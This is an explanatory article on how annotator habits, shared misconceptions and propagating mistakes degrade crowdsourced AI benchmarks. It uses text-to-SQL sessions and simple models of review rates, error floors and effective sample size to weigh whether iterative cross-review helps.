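# Annotator bias and error accumulation in crowdsourced benchmarks, and whether iterative cross-review fixes them

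## How people write benchmark questions, and where bias and errors enter

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how well an AI system performs a task. Each question has a reference answer, called the gold answer, and the two together are called an item. A program compares the system's answers with the gold answers, and the share that match is the system's score. Paid workers write the items for many benchmarks. Researchers call these workers annotators, even when they write new text rather than label existing text.

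When one annotator writes a long run of items, the items can reflect that person's habits, which is a form of annotator bias. A mistake in an early item can also carry over into later items that build on it, which is called error accumulation. One proposed remedy is iterative cross-review, in which each annotator checks and corrects the previous person's item, adds another and passes the series to the next person.

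This work is usually called crowdsourcing. In *Bias in, Bias out*, Cui, Huang and Adel (2025) trace a shift from small datasets, which trained experts labelled by detailed rules, to large ones from online platforms, where consistency was harder to maintain. The crowd can still be so small that one person's style affects a good part of a benchmark. Three industry experts from Alibaba's internal crowdsourcing platform wrote the questions and answers for *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026), a database benchmark. For *SParC* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 15 college students wrote 4,298 question series, and the busiest student took on 13.1% of the 4,437 starting points, or about 580.

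### A short session of questions to a database

Text-to-SQL is a convenient task for seeing how this happens. The system receives a question in ordinary language and has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for getting data out of tables. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SeSQL*, a paper on a Chinese text-to-SQL dataset, print a series of questions about television ratings. A simplified version, with invented figures, needs only one table, named `channels`:

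| name | market_share | live_attention |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour TV | 0.18 | 0.0004 |
| City One | 0.12 | 0.0031 |
| Sport 24 | 0.10 | 0.0022 |
| Kids Plus | 0.04 | 0.0012 |

A user wants to know which channels have a market share of at least 10%. The gold answer is this query:

`SELECT name FROM channels WHERE market_share >= 0.10`

SELECT gives the column to show, FROM gives the table, and WHERE gives a condition that each row must meet. The sign `>=` means "at least". The query returns Harbour TV, City One and Sport 24. Then the user asks which of those have live attention above 0.1%:

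`SELECT name FROM channels WHERE market_share >= 0.10 AND live_attention > 0.001`

Now only City One and Sport 24 remain. Someone who saw only the follow-up would not know what "those" meant and would have no reason to leave out Kids Plus, which has enough live attention but a market share of only 4%. A series of questions in which later ones depend on earlier ones is called a session. In *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up may even concern a table that the earlier query created or changed.

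There are many ways to write a correct query, so comparing the text of two queries is a poor test. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), who introduced the widely used BIRD benchmark in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, instead run the system's query and the gold query on the same database and compare the results. They call the share of matches execution accuracy. If the gold query is wrong, though, a system that answers correctly is marked wrong.

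### From recruiting to release

In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) gathered the recommended steps for building a dataset. They then read 591 papers that introduced text datasets to see which steps people took. Of these papers, 314 reported human annotation or validation.

Organizers first decide what the data is for, how much money they have, and how good the result has to be. They then write guidelines, the rules and worked examples that annotators will follow. In a pilot study, a few people try the guidelines on difficult cases while they are still easy to change. Recruiting often includes a qualification test. Candidates for the Alibaba benchmark had to pass a test of ten SQL-writing tasks and trained on the guidelines before starting work.

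Klie and colleagues recommend working in batches and inspecting each one, so that the organisers can retrain annotators, send work back or correct the guidelines before the next batch. Projects divide the work differently. For BIRD, one group of annotators wrote the questions and another wrote the SQL. For SParC, a single student wrote all the questions in each session and then translated them into SQL.

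Once the items have been checked, the organisers publish part of the data, often hold back a test set (BIRD's covers 15 databases that outsiders never see) and open a leaderboard. From then on, a fault in an item affects every system tested on it until someone corrects the item.

Many papers mention few of these steps. Among the datasets with human annotation, Klie and colleagues found a validation step in 41%, a pilot study in 22%, and a qualification test and annotator training in 18% each. They rated the quality management of 30% of the works as subpar. These figures reflect only what the papers report, so actual practice may be somewhat better.

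Bias can enter before anyone writes an item. Cui and colleagues distinguish instruction bias, which comes from the wording and design of the task, from annotator bias, which comes from the people doing it. If all the writers follow the same misleading guideline, rotating them does not remove the slant it introduces.

### Habits, artifacts and errors

Suppose the writer of the channel session always continues by adding a condition, first a minimum market share, then a minimum of live attention, then a minimum number of subscribers. Every question is clear and every query is right, but the sessions keep testing the same move, so they would not reveal that a system fails when a user changes the subject. Huang and colleagues noticed this habit in their early trials, where annotators kept to "a few fixed patterns" for new questions. The researchers attributed it to the annotators' ways of thinking,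 background knowledge and wish to work fast.

An annotation artifact is a surface pattern that reveals the answer without the intended reasoning. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which examined a task where annotators see a sentence and write three more: one that follows from it, one that may or may not be true, and one that contradicts it. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, an annotator wrote a contradiction in which she is *not* taking money for any of them. If annotators use "not" whenever they need a contradiction, the word alone predicts the label. A simple text classifier could label many of the written sentences correctly without seeing the original sentence.

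In text-to-SQL benchmarks, the wording of a question can nearly give away the query. *KaggleDBQA* (2021) compares several datasets and finds that questions in Spider, a popular English one, often contain the exact names of database columns, which real users seldom know. A system could correctly answer a question such as "List name where market_share is at least 0.10" by matching strings. The KaggleDBQA team gave its annotators descriptions of the columns instead of the names and asked them not to copy the descriptions word for word. The resulting questions had little overlap with the column names, which suggests that part of the problem comes from the instructions rather than the writers.

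Artifacts are easy to overcount, because a model that answers correctly without seeing the question may have inferred it from the options. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a model choosing the correct answer from options that include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. The model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other options do not degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and in effect answer it as intended. When they excluded cases where the model had reconstructed the question, the estimated share of TruthfulQA items with shortcuts fell from 83% to 6%.

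An error, finally, is a gold answer that is wrong or a question that allows more than one reasonable reading. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, sort the errors they found into four groups:

- The query does not do what the question asks for. Some BIRD questions want values strictly between two limits, while the gold query uses BETWEEN, which in SQL includes the limits.
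- The query does not fit the data. One event in a student club's database can have several budget rows, and the gold query fails to add them up.
- The annotator has a fact wrong. One BIRD item equates grades 1 through 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten.
- The question is ambiguous. One item mentions the "doctor's diagnosis" in a database where two different tables have a diagnosis column.

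In the channel session, an annotator who types `>` instead of `>=` leaves out Sport 24, whose share is exactly 10%. If the writer of the follow-up copies the condition, Sport 24 will be missing from that answer too. Whether anyone notices depends partly on the data. If Sport 24's share were 11%, the wrong query and the right one would return identical rows. Jin and colleagues encountered this problem when they corrected a sample of 100 BIRD items. For six of them, they had to change the database so that wrong queries would no longer pass as correct.

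A dataset can have any one of these faults without the others. The sessions that only ever add conditions may contain no mistakes, a varied set of questions can have wrong gold answers, and the wording of a correct item can give away its answer. A revision can also improve a benchmark in one respect and worsen it in another. MMLU-Pro revised the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU by having language models write additional wrong options to make the items harder. Scores fell, but Balepur and colleagues, who used language models as judges, estimate that the share of items with a supposedly wrong option that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. Evidence that a workflow makes data more varied is therefore little help in judging whether the answers are right, and vice versa.

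### Four ways to check an item

In the simplest check, a second annotator sees the first annotator's question and query and corrects any mistakes they find. *Text Annotation Handbook* (Stollenwerk, Öhman and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which annotators finish their parts of a batch and then swap. Reviewing existing work saves time, but the reviewer reads an answer before forming one and may stay too close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

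In independent re-annotation, a second person writes a query from the question alone, and someone compares its result with the first. BIRD's SQL was checked this way. Two annotators worked without discussion, and the team kept the queries that returned identical results. Li and colleagues reason that two skilled people are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong result on a large database. That is plausible for careless mistakes, but less so for misunderstandings with a common source. Jin and colleagues found five BIRD questions about schools whose gold queries lack a filter that separates schools from school districts. The database's description file had marked the relevant column as "unuseful", and two people who relied on that file could easily have made the same omission.

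Annotators can resolve disagreements by discussing them. In one scheme from the handbook, two people annotate each part of a batch separately, and then the whole group reviews only the conflicts. If one annotator has written `>` and the other `>=`, a short discussion of "at least" settles it, and both will probably remember the answer. Stollenwerk and colleagues also recommend discussion in ordinary reviewing, where the reviewer could otherwise overwrite the first annotator's work without consulting them.

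In adjudication, a third person, usually a senior one, makes the final decision. For BIRD, experts looked at the queries whose results differed. When many people label the same item, a majority vote often replaces the expert.

Different parts of an item need different checks. Two annotators who each write a follow-up to the first channel question will produce different follow-ups, and neither is wrong, so there is nothing to reconcile. This is why, as Klie and colleagues note, agreement scores and adjudication usually do not apply to freely written text. A text-to-SQL item contains both a freely written question and a query. Independent re-annotation works for the query, but somebody more or less has to read the question to judge its clarity and its place in the session.

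Projects combine these checks. After students wrote the SParC sessions, native English speakers reviewed every example at least once, and another group ran all the queries. The most experienced annotator then checked everything a final time, and the team discarded 139 sessions at this step. But because review began only after a student had finished a session, an error in the first question could already have spread to later ones.

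### The two claims

In SeSQL, each annotator checks the previous contribution, adds to the session and passes it to another annotator. Huang and colleagues claim that rotating writers reduces annotator bias, because a session no longer reflects only the few patterns one person uses. They also claim that checking each item before anyone writes the next stops errors from accumulating, because a wrong query is corrected before another builds on it. They base both claims on what they observed during the project. They did not run a controlled experiment comparing the workflow with single-annotator sessions, which they considered too expensive.

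Rotating writers and reviewing each item as it arrives are separate changes, and a project could make either one without the other. If it rotated writers but checked nothing until the end, the sessions might be varied but full of mistakes carried over from earlier questions. If it kept one writer per session and had a reviewer check every item as it arrived, the sessions might be correct but all sound alike. Comparing the complete SeSQL workflow with single-annotator sessions would therefore not show which change caused any improvement.

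## How one writer's habits enter the data and how they are measured

Crowdsourcing platforms usually pay by the item, so annotators have a good reason to reuse a question that worked. If a question earns 50 cents and takes four minutes to think up, a writer who finds a formula that takes two minutes doubles their hourly pay. An organiser who checks items one at a time will miss the habit, because it shows only across many items by the same person.

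One person's habits affect a dataset more when that person writes more of it. Organisers often screen many candidates and have a small group of the best write most of the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, counted the items per writer in three datasets. OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, had 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of it. CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions on everyday knowledge, and the five busiest of its 132 writers wrote about 70% of them. The work was more spread out in MNLI, which has 402,517 sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The top five of its 380 writers produced about 22% of the pairs.

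### Imitating the examples

Annotators pick up some habits from the sample questions in their guidelines. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) measured this in 14 benchmarks by finding the most common pattern of two or more words in each benchmark's samples and then searching the finished data for it. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the samples and 60.5% of the items annotators wrote. In Quoref, a reading test, 36% of the samples and nearly 60% of the collected questions used "What is the name" or something close to it. In the part of MC-TACO that tests how long events last, all three samples and 87.6% of the test questions began with "how long".

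Some of these patterns are so broad that they are weak evidence of copying. For four of the benchmarks, the pattern is "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which would be common in almost any set of English questions. The average therefore probably overstates the copying, although Parmar and colleagues think it is an underestimate because they counted only one pattern per benchmark.

An experiment gives more direct evidence. Graduate students wrote questions for MC-TACO and Quoref, once with the samples in the instructions and once without. With samples, 68% of the MC-TACO questions followed the "how long" pattern, compared with 38% without. For Quoref, the shares were 32% and 8%. The students who saw no samples also used about twice as many different patterns. Only ten people took part, but the differences are large.

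Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random selection of questions from a growing pool, so that no single pattern dominates. Iterative cross-review might cause a milder version of the same problem, since each writer reads a colleague's question just before writing their own.

### Traces of low effort

Even with identical instructions, some people put in less work than others. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, looked for signs of this in 1,225 multiple-choice questions by 73 annotators. Each annotator read a paragraph from Wikipedia and had to write a difficult question about it with four options. The researchers recorded the time and the keystrokes, and then calculated several measures for each person:

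- how long they worked and how much they typed;
- how often they entered the correct answer as the first option, presumably because they had just thought of it;
- how often the answer came from the first or last sentence of the paragraph;
- how much their questions resembled one another;
- how much wording they copied from the paragraph.

None of these measures proves that someone took a shortcut, since a careful writer may think for a long time and then type a short question. To check the measures, the researchers gave the annotators a psychological test of how readily people accept the first answer that comes to mind. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The measures correlated moderately with the test scores, most strongly when the researchers combined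 the measures into one.

They also used partial-input baselines, which are models given too little of each item to answer it in the intended way. If such a model does much better than chance, the items probably contain some other clue to the answer. A model given no paragraph answered 42% of the four-option questions correctly, and one given the paragraph and options but no question answered 59%, compared with 25% by chance. These models did better on questions by annotators who showed more signs of low effort. The link was much weaker for single questions than for averages per annotator, which is a good reason to record who wrote each question.

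Malaviya and colleagues found almost no correlation between the measures and how many questions a person had already written, though they had expected tired annotators to take more shortcuts. Each person was supposed to write at most 32 questions, so the result may not hold for someone who writes hundreds. Still, it gives little support to using shorter turns to keep writers fresh. The differences were between people, and someone who hurries in one session may well hurry in the others.

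### Learning the writer instead of the task

In 2019, researchers usually tested a language model by training it on part of a benchmark and scoring it on the rest. They split the items at random, so the same people had usually written both parts. A model could therefore score higher by learning how those people wrote. Geva and colleagues tested this with BERT, one of the strongest language models at the time.

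They first added the writer's ID to every item, which would raise accuracy only if writers had habits related to the answer. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, though the increase on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

A model normally isn't given the writer's ID, so the next experiment tested whether BERT could recognise the writer from the text. It assigned each item to one of the five writers who had produced the most items, or to "other". The researchers scored it with F1, which is 1 when a model finds all of a writer's items and attributes no others to that writer. BERT recognised the main writers well in CommonsenseQA but poorly in MNLI.

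Finally, they made annotator-disjoint splits, in which nobody who wrote a test item also wrote a training item, and compared accuracy on these splits with accuracy on random splits of the same size. Some test sets contained all the items by one prolific writer, and others contained the items by five people who had each written few.

| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without writer's ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
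| Accuracy with writer's ID | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Recognising busy writers (F1) | 0.8 for the busiest | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Change in points, one busy unseen writer | −13.5 to +8.2 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −3.0 to +4.6 |
| Change in points, five minor unseen writers | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

The large drops are all in OpenBookQA, where accuracy fell for every group of five minor writers, once by 23 points. For the other two datasets, accuracy on unfamiliar writers went up about as often as it went down. The CommonsenseQA groups also had only roughly 40 to 100 questions each, and their results varied a great deal between runs.

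Accuracy can also drop because the unfamiliar writer wrote harder questions. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of a busy writer's items from the test set into the training set, and removed other training items to keep its size constant. These examples should help a lot if the model was unused to the writer, but make little difference if the questions were just hard. Accuracy rose quickly on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10 to 20 points. It hardly changed on MNLI, so the differences between its writers seem to come mostly from difficulty. The researchers think MNLI's size and more even distribution of work made the model less dependent on particular writers.

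The test does not show exactly what the model learned. A person who writes hundreds of questions may repeat topics as well as phrases, and training on some of those questions would help the model with both.

Malaviya and colleagues later say their data replicate the result, but their figures support it less clearly. They trained models on questions from randomly chosen writers, tested them on other writers' questions, and compared this with training on a random mix. In six of seven comparisons, the difference was under one point. Accuracy was lower when they trained on the writers with the strongest signs of low effort. When they chose those writers by the combined measure, accuracy was 83.4%, against 86.9% for randomly chosen writers. Who wrote the training data therefore seems to matter more than whether the model had been trained on the test writers' questions.

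### When nobody trains on the benchmark

Developers now mostly test general-purpose models without training them on the benchmark's training set, and many benchmarks do not have one. A model that has never seen a writer's other items cannot learn that writer's habits from them. Geva and colleagues recommended having different people write the training and test items. This is still good advice for models trained on a benchmark, but that is no longer the main use of these datasets.

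Narrow coverage remains a problem however a model was trained. If nearly nine in ten questions about duration begin with "how long", the score is little evidence of how well a model handles other phrasings, such as "Will the film be over by dinner?" Parmar and colleagues found that small models trained only on items with the dominant pattern scored 55.9 on average on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. After training on all the items, the averages were 56.4 and 52.4. The gap narrowed to 1.4 points with a larger version of T5 but was still almost five points with a larger version of BART.

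Today's models are far stronger and would probably handle the unusual wordings better, but that does not help with questions that a benchmark leaves out. Organisers can look for such gaps by counting the patterns in each writer's questions or, for text-to-SQL, in each writer's queries.

### Answering without the question

A benchmark's answers can also be easy to guess. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual partial-input baseline is a model that is given only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so chance is 10%. On a revised TruthfulQA with two options per question, it scored 83%. It scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that was meant to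 contain fewer clues in the options.

These numbers are less terrible than they look, for two reasons. First, the small model had trained on other items from the same source, so it could learn their regularities. Without this training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, and that condition is closer to testing a model that has never seen the benchmark. Second, the worst cases often involve options that a language model wrote, as in MMLU-Pro, so they reflect machine habits more than human ones.

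Stronger models can do well from the options alone without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on three benchmarks, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers also read several models' written reasoning. Some of it was silly, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it then picked the correct option, and 9% of the time if it picked a wrong one. The researchers treat this reasoning as soft evidence, since it may not show how a model reached its answer, but it suggests that some of this success takes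 real knowledge.

A medical study, *From Small to Large* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The strongest of its twelve models reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions from their four answer options, and the models that did best at this also tended to have the highest ordinary scores. Some models may have recalled the questions from training data, which often includes published benchmarks.

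In their BenchMarker audit, Balepur and colleagues found shortcuts in more than a fifth of SocialIQA, a crowdsourced benchmark about social situations, even excluding reconstructed questions. Removing such items from 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten models, while removing badly written items moved some models by up to two places. Guessable answers may therefore be a bigger problem for what a score means than for how models rank.

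Text-to-SQL items have no options to guess from, but a similar baseline could give a model the first query of the channel session and ask it to predict the second without seeing the follow-up question. The model could not know the exact condition, but if adding another condition with AND were the right form nearly every time, the sessions would test much less than they appear to.

### How many independent items a benchmark has

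Habits also make a score less precise. Suppose a system finds one writer's questions easy because they all follow the same formula. Its results on the first 49 then partly predict its result on the fiftieth, so the fiftieth adds less information than a question from somebody new.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, which Leslie Kish described in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts grouped by the person who wrote them. Let *n* be the number of items, *m* the number that each writer contributes, and *r* the correlation between a system's scores on two items by the same writer. If all the items were independent, the variance of the average score would be the variance of a single item's score divided by *n*. But each item has *m* − 1 others by the same writer, and each of these adds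 a share *r* of that variance. The total is larger by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective number of items. If 50 writers produce a benchmark of 5,000 items, *m* is 100. Assuming *r* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and the effective number of items is 5,000 / 5.95, or about 840. The benchmark measures a system's accuracy about as precisely as 840 items by 840 different people would.

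The value of *r* is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. For a system that answers 70% of the 5,000 items correctly, the outcomes are:

| *r* | Design effect | Effective items | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 2,513 | ±1.8 points |
| 0.03 | 3.97 | 1,259 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 840 | ±3.1 points |
| 0.10 | 10.9 | 459 | ±4.2 points |

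The experiments of Geva and colleagues give a rough estimate of *r*, the share of the total variance that lies between writers. Across the five busiest OpenBookQA writers, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 8 points, a variance of roughly 0.007. The total variance of a right-or-wrong score near 50% accuracy is 0.25, so *r* is about 0.03. The same calculation gives about 0.01 for CommonsenseQA and MNLI. Five writers per dataset and one old model are limited evidence, but an *r* of 0.05 looks rather pessimistic.

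On the other hand, the example assumes that everyone writes the same amount. Busy writers create many more pairs of related items, which increases the design effect. If five people wrote the same shares of the 5,000 items as the top five did in CommonsenseQA, an *r* of 0.05 would leave fewer than 200 effective items, and even an *r* of 0.01 would leave fewer than 850.

By the same formula, organisers can raise the effective number more by recruiting writers than by adding items. With the original 50 writers and an *r* of 0.05, doubling the benchmark to 10,000 items raises the effective number only from 840 to 913. Dividing the original 5,000 items among 100 writers raises it to 1,449.

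Rotating writers among sessions does not change how many questions each person writes. If fifty people write 100 questions each, each person can fill 20 sessions with five questions apiece or add one question to each of 100 sessions. Rotation mixes several people's habits within each session, which is what Huang and colleagues wanted for SeSQL, but it makes the benchmark as a whole more precise only if reading other people's questions changes how each person writes.

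The design effect is an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, and it applies to the score of one system. When two systems answer the same items, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores on items by the same writer, which may be weaker. If the organisers publish who wrote each item, clustered standard errors are a better method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that works directly from the scores, so nobody has to assume a value for *r*. The margin of error widens if items in the same group tend to fall above or below the average together. Outsiders need the writers' IDs to calculate these standard errors or any of the measures of low effort.

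### Different writers, the same language model

All of this assumes that different people have different habits, which is less certain now that annotators can ask a language model to write for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, nine of whom said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed responses that seemed to come from a language model. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported this more often (60%), so some of the others may have missed it. Fourteen of the 44 mentioned that different workers had sent in very similar text.

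Suspected language model use varies widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people on two platforms to answer a short questionnaire about drones in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a language model or who copied and pasted suspiciously, for example by copying the survey's text and then pasting in text from elsewhere. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

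Participants answered a question about whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged participants in the main comparison, 16 named a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the others named a scientist. The flagged participants' longer answers about how drone operators should handle personal data were also more alike, averaging 0.535 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.347 for the rest.

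Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have answered many times, which would make the answers more alike with or without a language model. The study also used survey answers, which take less care to write than benchmark items. A project with a small, trained team is probably better placed than one that recruits strangers, but it would still have to check. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was a poor solution because 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in answer to an open question.

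In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave several language models the instructions that crowdworkers had received for SNLI, an older dataset for the same task as MNLI. A classifier given only the newly written sentence, without the original, correctly labeled 72% of the human examples and between 86% and 96% of those by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. GPT-4 often contradicted sentences in the same way, writing "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a set of 133,629 training pairs.

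In a sample of 300, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for the human data, so a reviewer who checked only whether each answer was correct would have found few errors. The models also shared habits. A classifier trained on one model's sentences did better on another model's sentences than on human-written ones. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety, especially if asked to.

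Shared use of a language model could reduce the effective size of the 5,000-item benchmark more than any single prolific writer. Suppose the 50 annotators take a third of their items from the same model, and these items are as closely related as those by one person, with *r* again at 0.05. The model then counts as one very productive writer, and the effective number of items falls from 840 to about 160. Passing a session from one annotator to the next adds little variety if both paste in suggestions from the same model.

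## How errors accumulate along a session, and what review can do in theory

Suppose each gold answer in a session has the same chance *p* of being wrong, whatever came before it. All *n* answers are then correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5% and the session has five items, that is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so about 23% of such sessions contain at least one wrong answer even though 95% of the items are right. Five is a realistic length, since the sessions Huang and colleagues collected for SeSQL average 5.4 questions. At ten items, the longest they allowed, only about 60% of sessions would be free of errors.

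### When one mistake leads to the next

The formula treats the items as independent, but a follow-up query usually repeats part of the previous query, including any mistake, like the `>` in the channel session.

If the chance of an error is 5% for the first item and after any correct item, but 50% after a wrong one, the second item is wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 7.25%. The probability rises to 8.3% for the third item, 8.7% for the fourth and 8.9% for the fifth. Across 1,000 five-item sessions, this produces 382 wrong items, compared with 250 if errors were independent. The total would be 702 if a wrong item always made the next one wrong.

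The share of sessions without any error is still 77%, because nothing can spread until someone makes a first mistake. But propagation adds errors to the faulty sessions, which contain 1.1 wrong items on average if errors are independent, 1.7 in the 50% case and 3.1 if every error carries over. Propagation therefore matters a lot for a score that averages over questions, and much less for one that counts a session as solved only when every answer matches.

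*A Unified Approach to Entity-Centric Context Tracking in Social Conversations* (2022) measured this effect in a model that tracks the people and things mentioned in a conversation. The model was less accurate when it worked from its own earlier output than when it received the correct record at each turn. The gap reached 24% at the fifth turn and then stayed at around 20%. Human annotators may do better, since they can notice that an earlier answer looks odd.

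### The same mistake in many sessions

A misconception can also produce errors in unrelated sessions. For example, none of the five BIRD queries that Jin and colleagues found without the filter for schools inherited the omission from another.

Suppose 20 people write 1,000 sessions of five items, or 250 items each. One of them thinks "between" always includes the limits, which makes a fifth of their items, or 50, wrong. If this person writes 50 whole sessions alone, the errors fall in about 34 of them, because some sessions contain several. If writers rotate and this person adds one item to each of 250 sessions, the errors fall in 50 sessions. Rotation removes none of the errors, and more sessions now contain one that a later writer could copy. However, the next writer probably knows what "between" means and can catch the error if they check the earlier items.

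Rotation also spreads out a person's bad spells. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (2024) includes two workers with more than 50,000 labels each. Their accuracy on one batch of tasks had a correlation of just over 0.3 with their accuracy on the next few. Someone having a bad afternoon is likely to mislabel several items in a row, and when one person annotates a whole session, those errors all fall in the same session.

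A worker's label for one item can affect their label for the next, even when the items are unrelated. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, compared crowdworkers' labels with expert labels, or with the average of many workers, to see whether the previous label still made a difference. When workers judged which of two events came first, they tended not to give the same answer twice in a row. Among the more accurate workers, the odds of giving an answer were about 43% lower if they had just given it than if they had just given the other one. When workers scored translations, their scores shifted towards the previous score, though only slightly for good workers. Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a different random order, but this doesn't help with a session, where the meaning of the questions depends partly on their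 order.

### What one review can do

A reviewer can improve an item by correcting an error or make it worse by "correcting" something that was right. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects, and let *f* be the share of correct items that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review, *p*′, has two parts:

*p*′ = *p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

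The errors left after review are those the reviewer missed and those the reviewer introduced. For example, suppose 10% of 1,000 items are wrong, and the reviewer detects 75% of the errors but spoils 1% of the correct items. The reviewer corrects 75 of the 100 errors, misses 25, and spoils nine of the 900 correct items. That leaves 34 errors, or 3.4%.

A second reviewer with the same abilities brings the rate down to 1.8%, a third to 1.4% and a fourth to 1.3%. After that, almost nothing changes, because the reviewers introduce errors about as fast as they remove them. Setting *p*′ equal to *p* and solving gives the floor:

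floor = *f* / (*d* + *f*)

In the example, the floor is 0.01 / 0.76, or about 1.3%. Review makes data worse if their error rate starts below the floor. If 1% of the items were wrong at first, one review would raise the error rate to 1.24%.

In a single review of data with many errors, finding more of them helps most. Raising *d* from 75% to 90% leaves 1.9% of the items wrong instead of 3.4%, while halving *f* leaves just under 3%. After many reviews, halving *f* helps more. It lowers the floor to 0.7%, while raising *d* lowers it only to 1.1%.

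These values of *d* and *f* are assumptions, and *d* could easily be much lower for a reviewer who reads the existing answer first and stays anchored to it. The equation also assumes that each new reviewer has the same chance of finding each remaining error, which is too optimistic.

### Errors that everyone makes

Some mistakes, such as a misspelt column name, are easy for anyone to catch. Others are shared errors, which the writer and the reviewer would both make, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading description of a column. Reviewers who would make the same error will all approve the item, however many there are.

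Suppose the reviewers share 30% of the original errors. Of the 100 errors in 1,000 items, they cannot find 30, and they have a 75% chance of finding each of the other 70.

| Number of reviews | Error rate, no shared errors | Error rate, 30% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 4.3% |

The first review still removes almost half the errors. By the fourth, 30 of the 43 remaining errors are shared, and a fifth review would remove almost none of those. Organisers who track only the number of corrections could easily mistake this for progress towards clean data, because the number falls from round to round in the same way whether the data is nearly clean or the reviewers have run out of errors they can recognise.

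Adjudication doesn't help here either, because the two annotators agree. Someone has to bring in different knowledge, for example by asking the people who maintain the database what a column means.

### Reviewing as the session grows

If errors spread, the timing of review should matter. Huang and colleagues make this point about CHASE, an earlier Chinese dataset, where review had to wait until a session was complete. Combining the equation with the propagation example gives an estimate of the difference. The table shows the number of wrong items in 1,000 five-item sessions, with *p* at 5%, *d* at 75% and *f* at 1%.

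| Chance of an error after a wrong item | No review | Review at the end | Review after each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no propagation) | 250 | 110 | 110 |
| 50% | 382 | 142 | 120 |
| 100% | 702 | 218 | 134 |

Without propagation, the timing of review makes no difference. In the middle row, review at the end removes 240 errors and early review removes another 22, a useful but small gain, so most of the benefit comes from checking at all. Timing becomes very important only when nearly every mistake carries over.

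The calculation slightly understates what review at the end can do, because it treats each copy of an error as a separate error to find. A reviewer who reads the whole session and spots the wrong `>` in the first query can fix every copy at once. The reviewer may also realize from a later question that an earlier query was based on a misunderstanding.

On the other hand, late corrections can take more work. With the wrong `>`, the first channel query returns only Harbour TV and City One, so the next writer might ask, "Which of the two has more live attention?" Once the reviewer corrects the query, it returns three channels and the follow-up no longer makes sense. Someone then has to rewrite it and anything that depends on it. Catching the error before anyone writes the follow-up avoids this rewriting.

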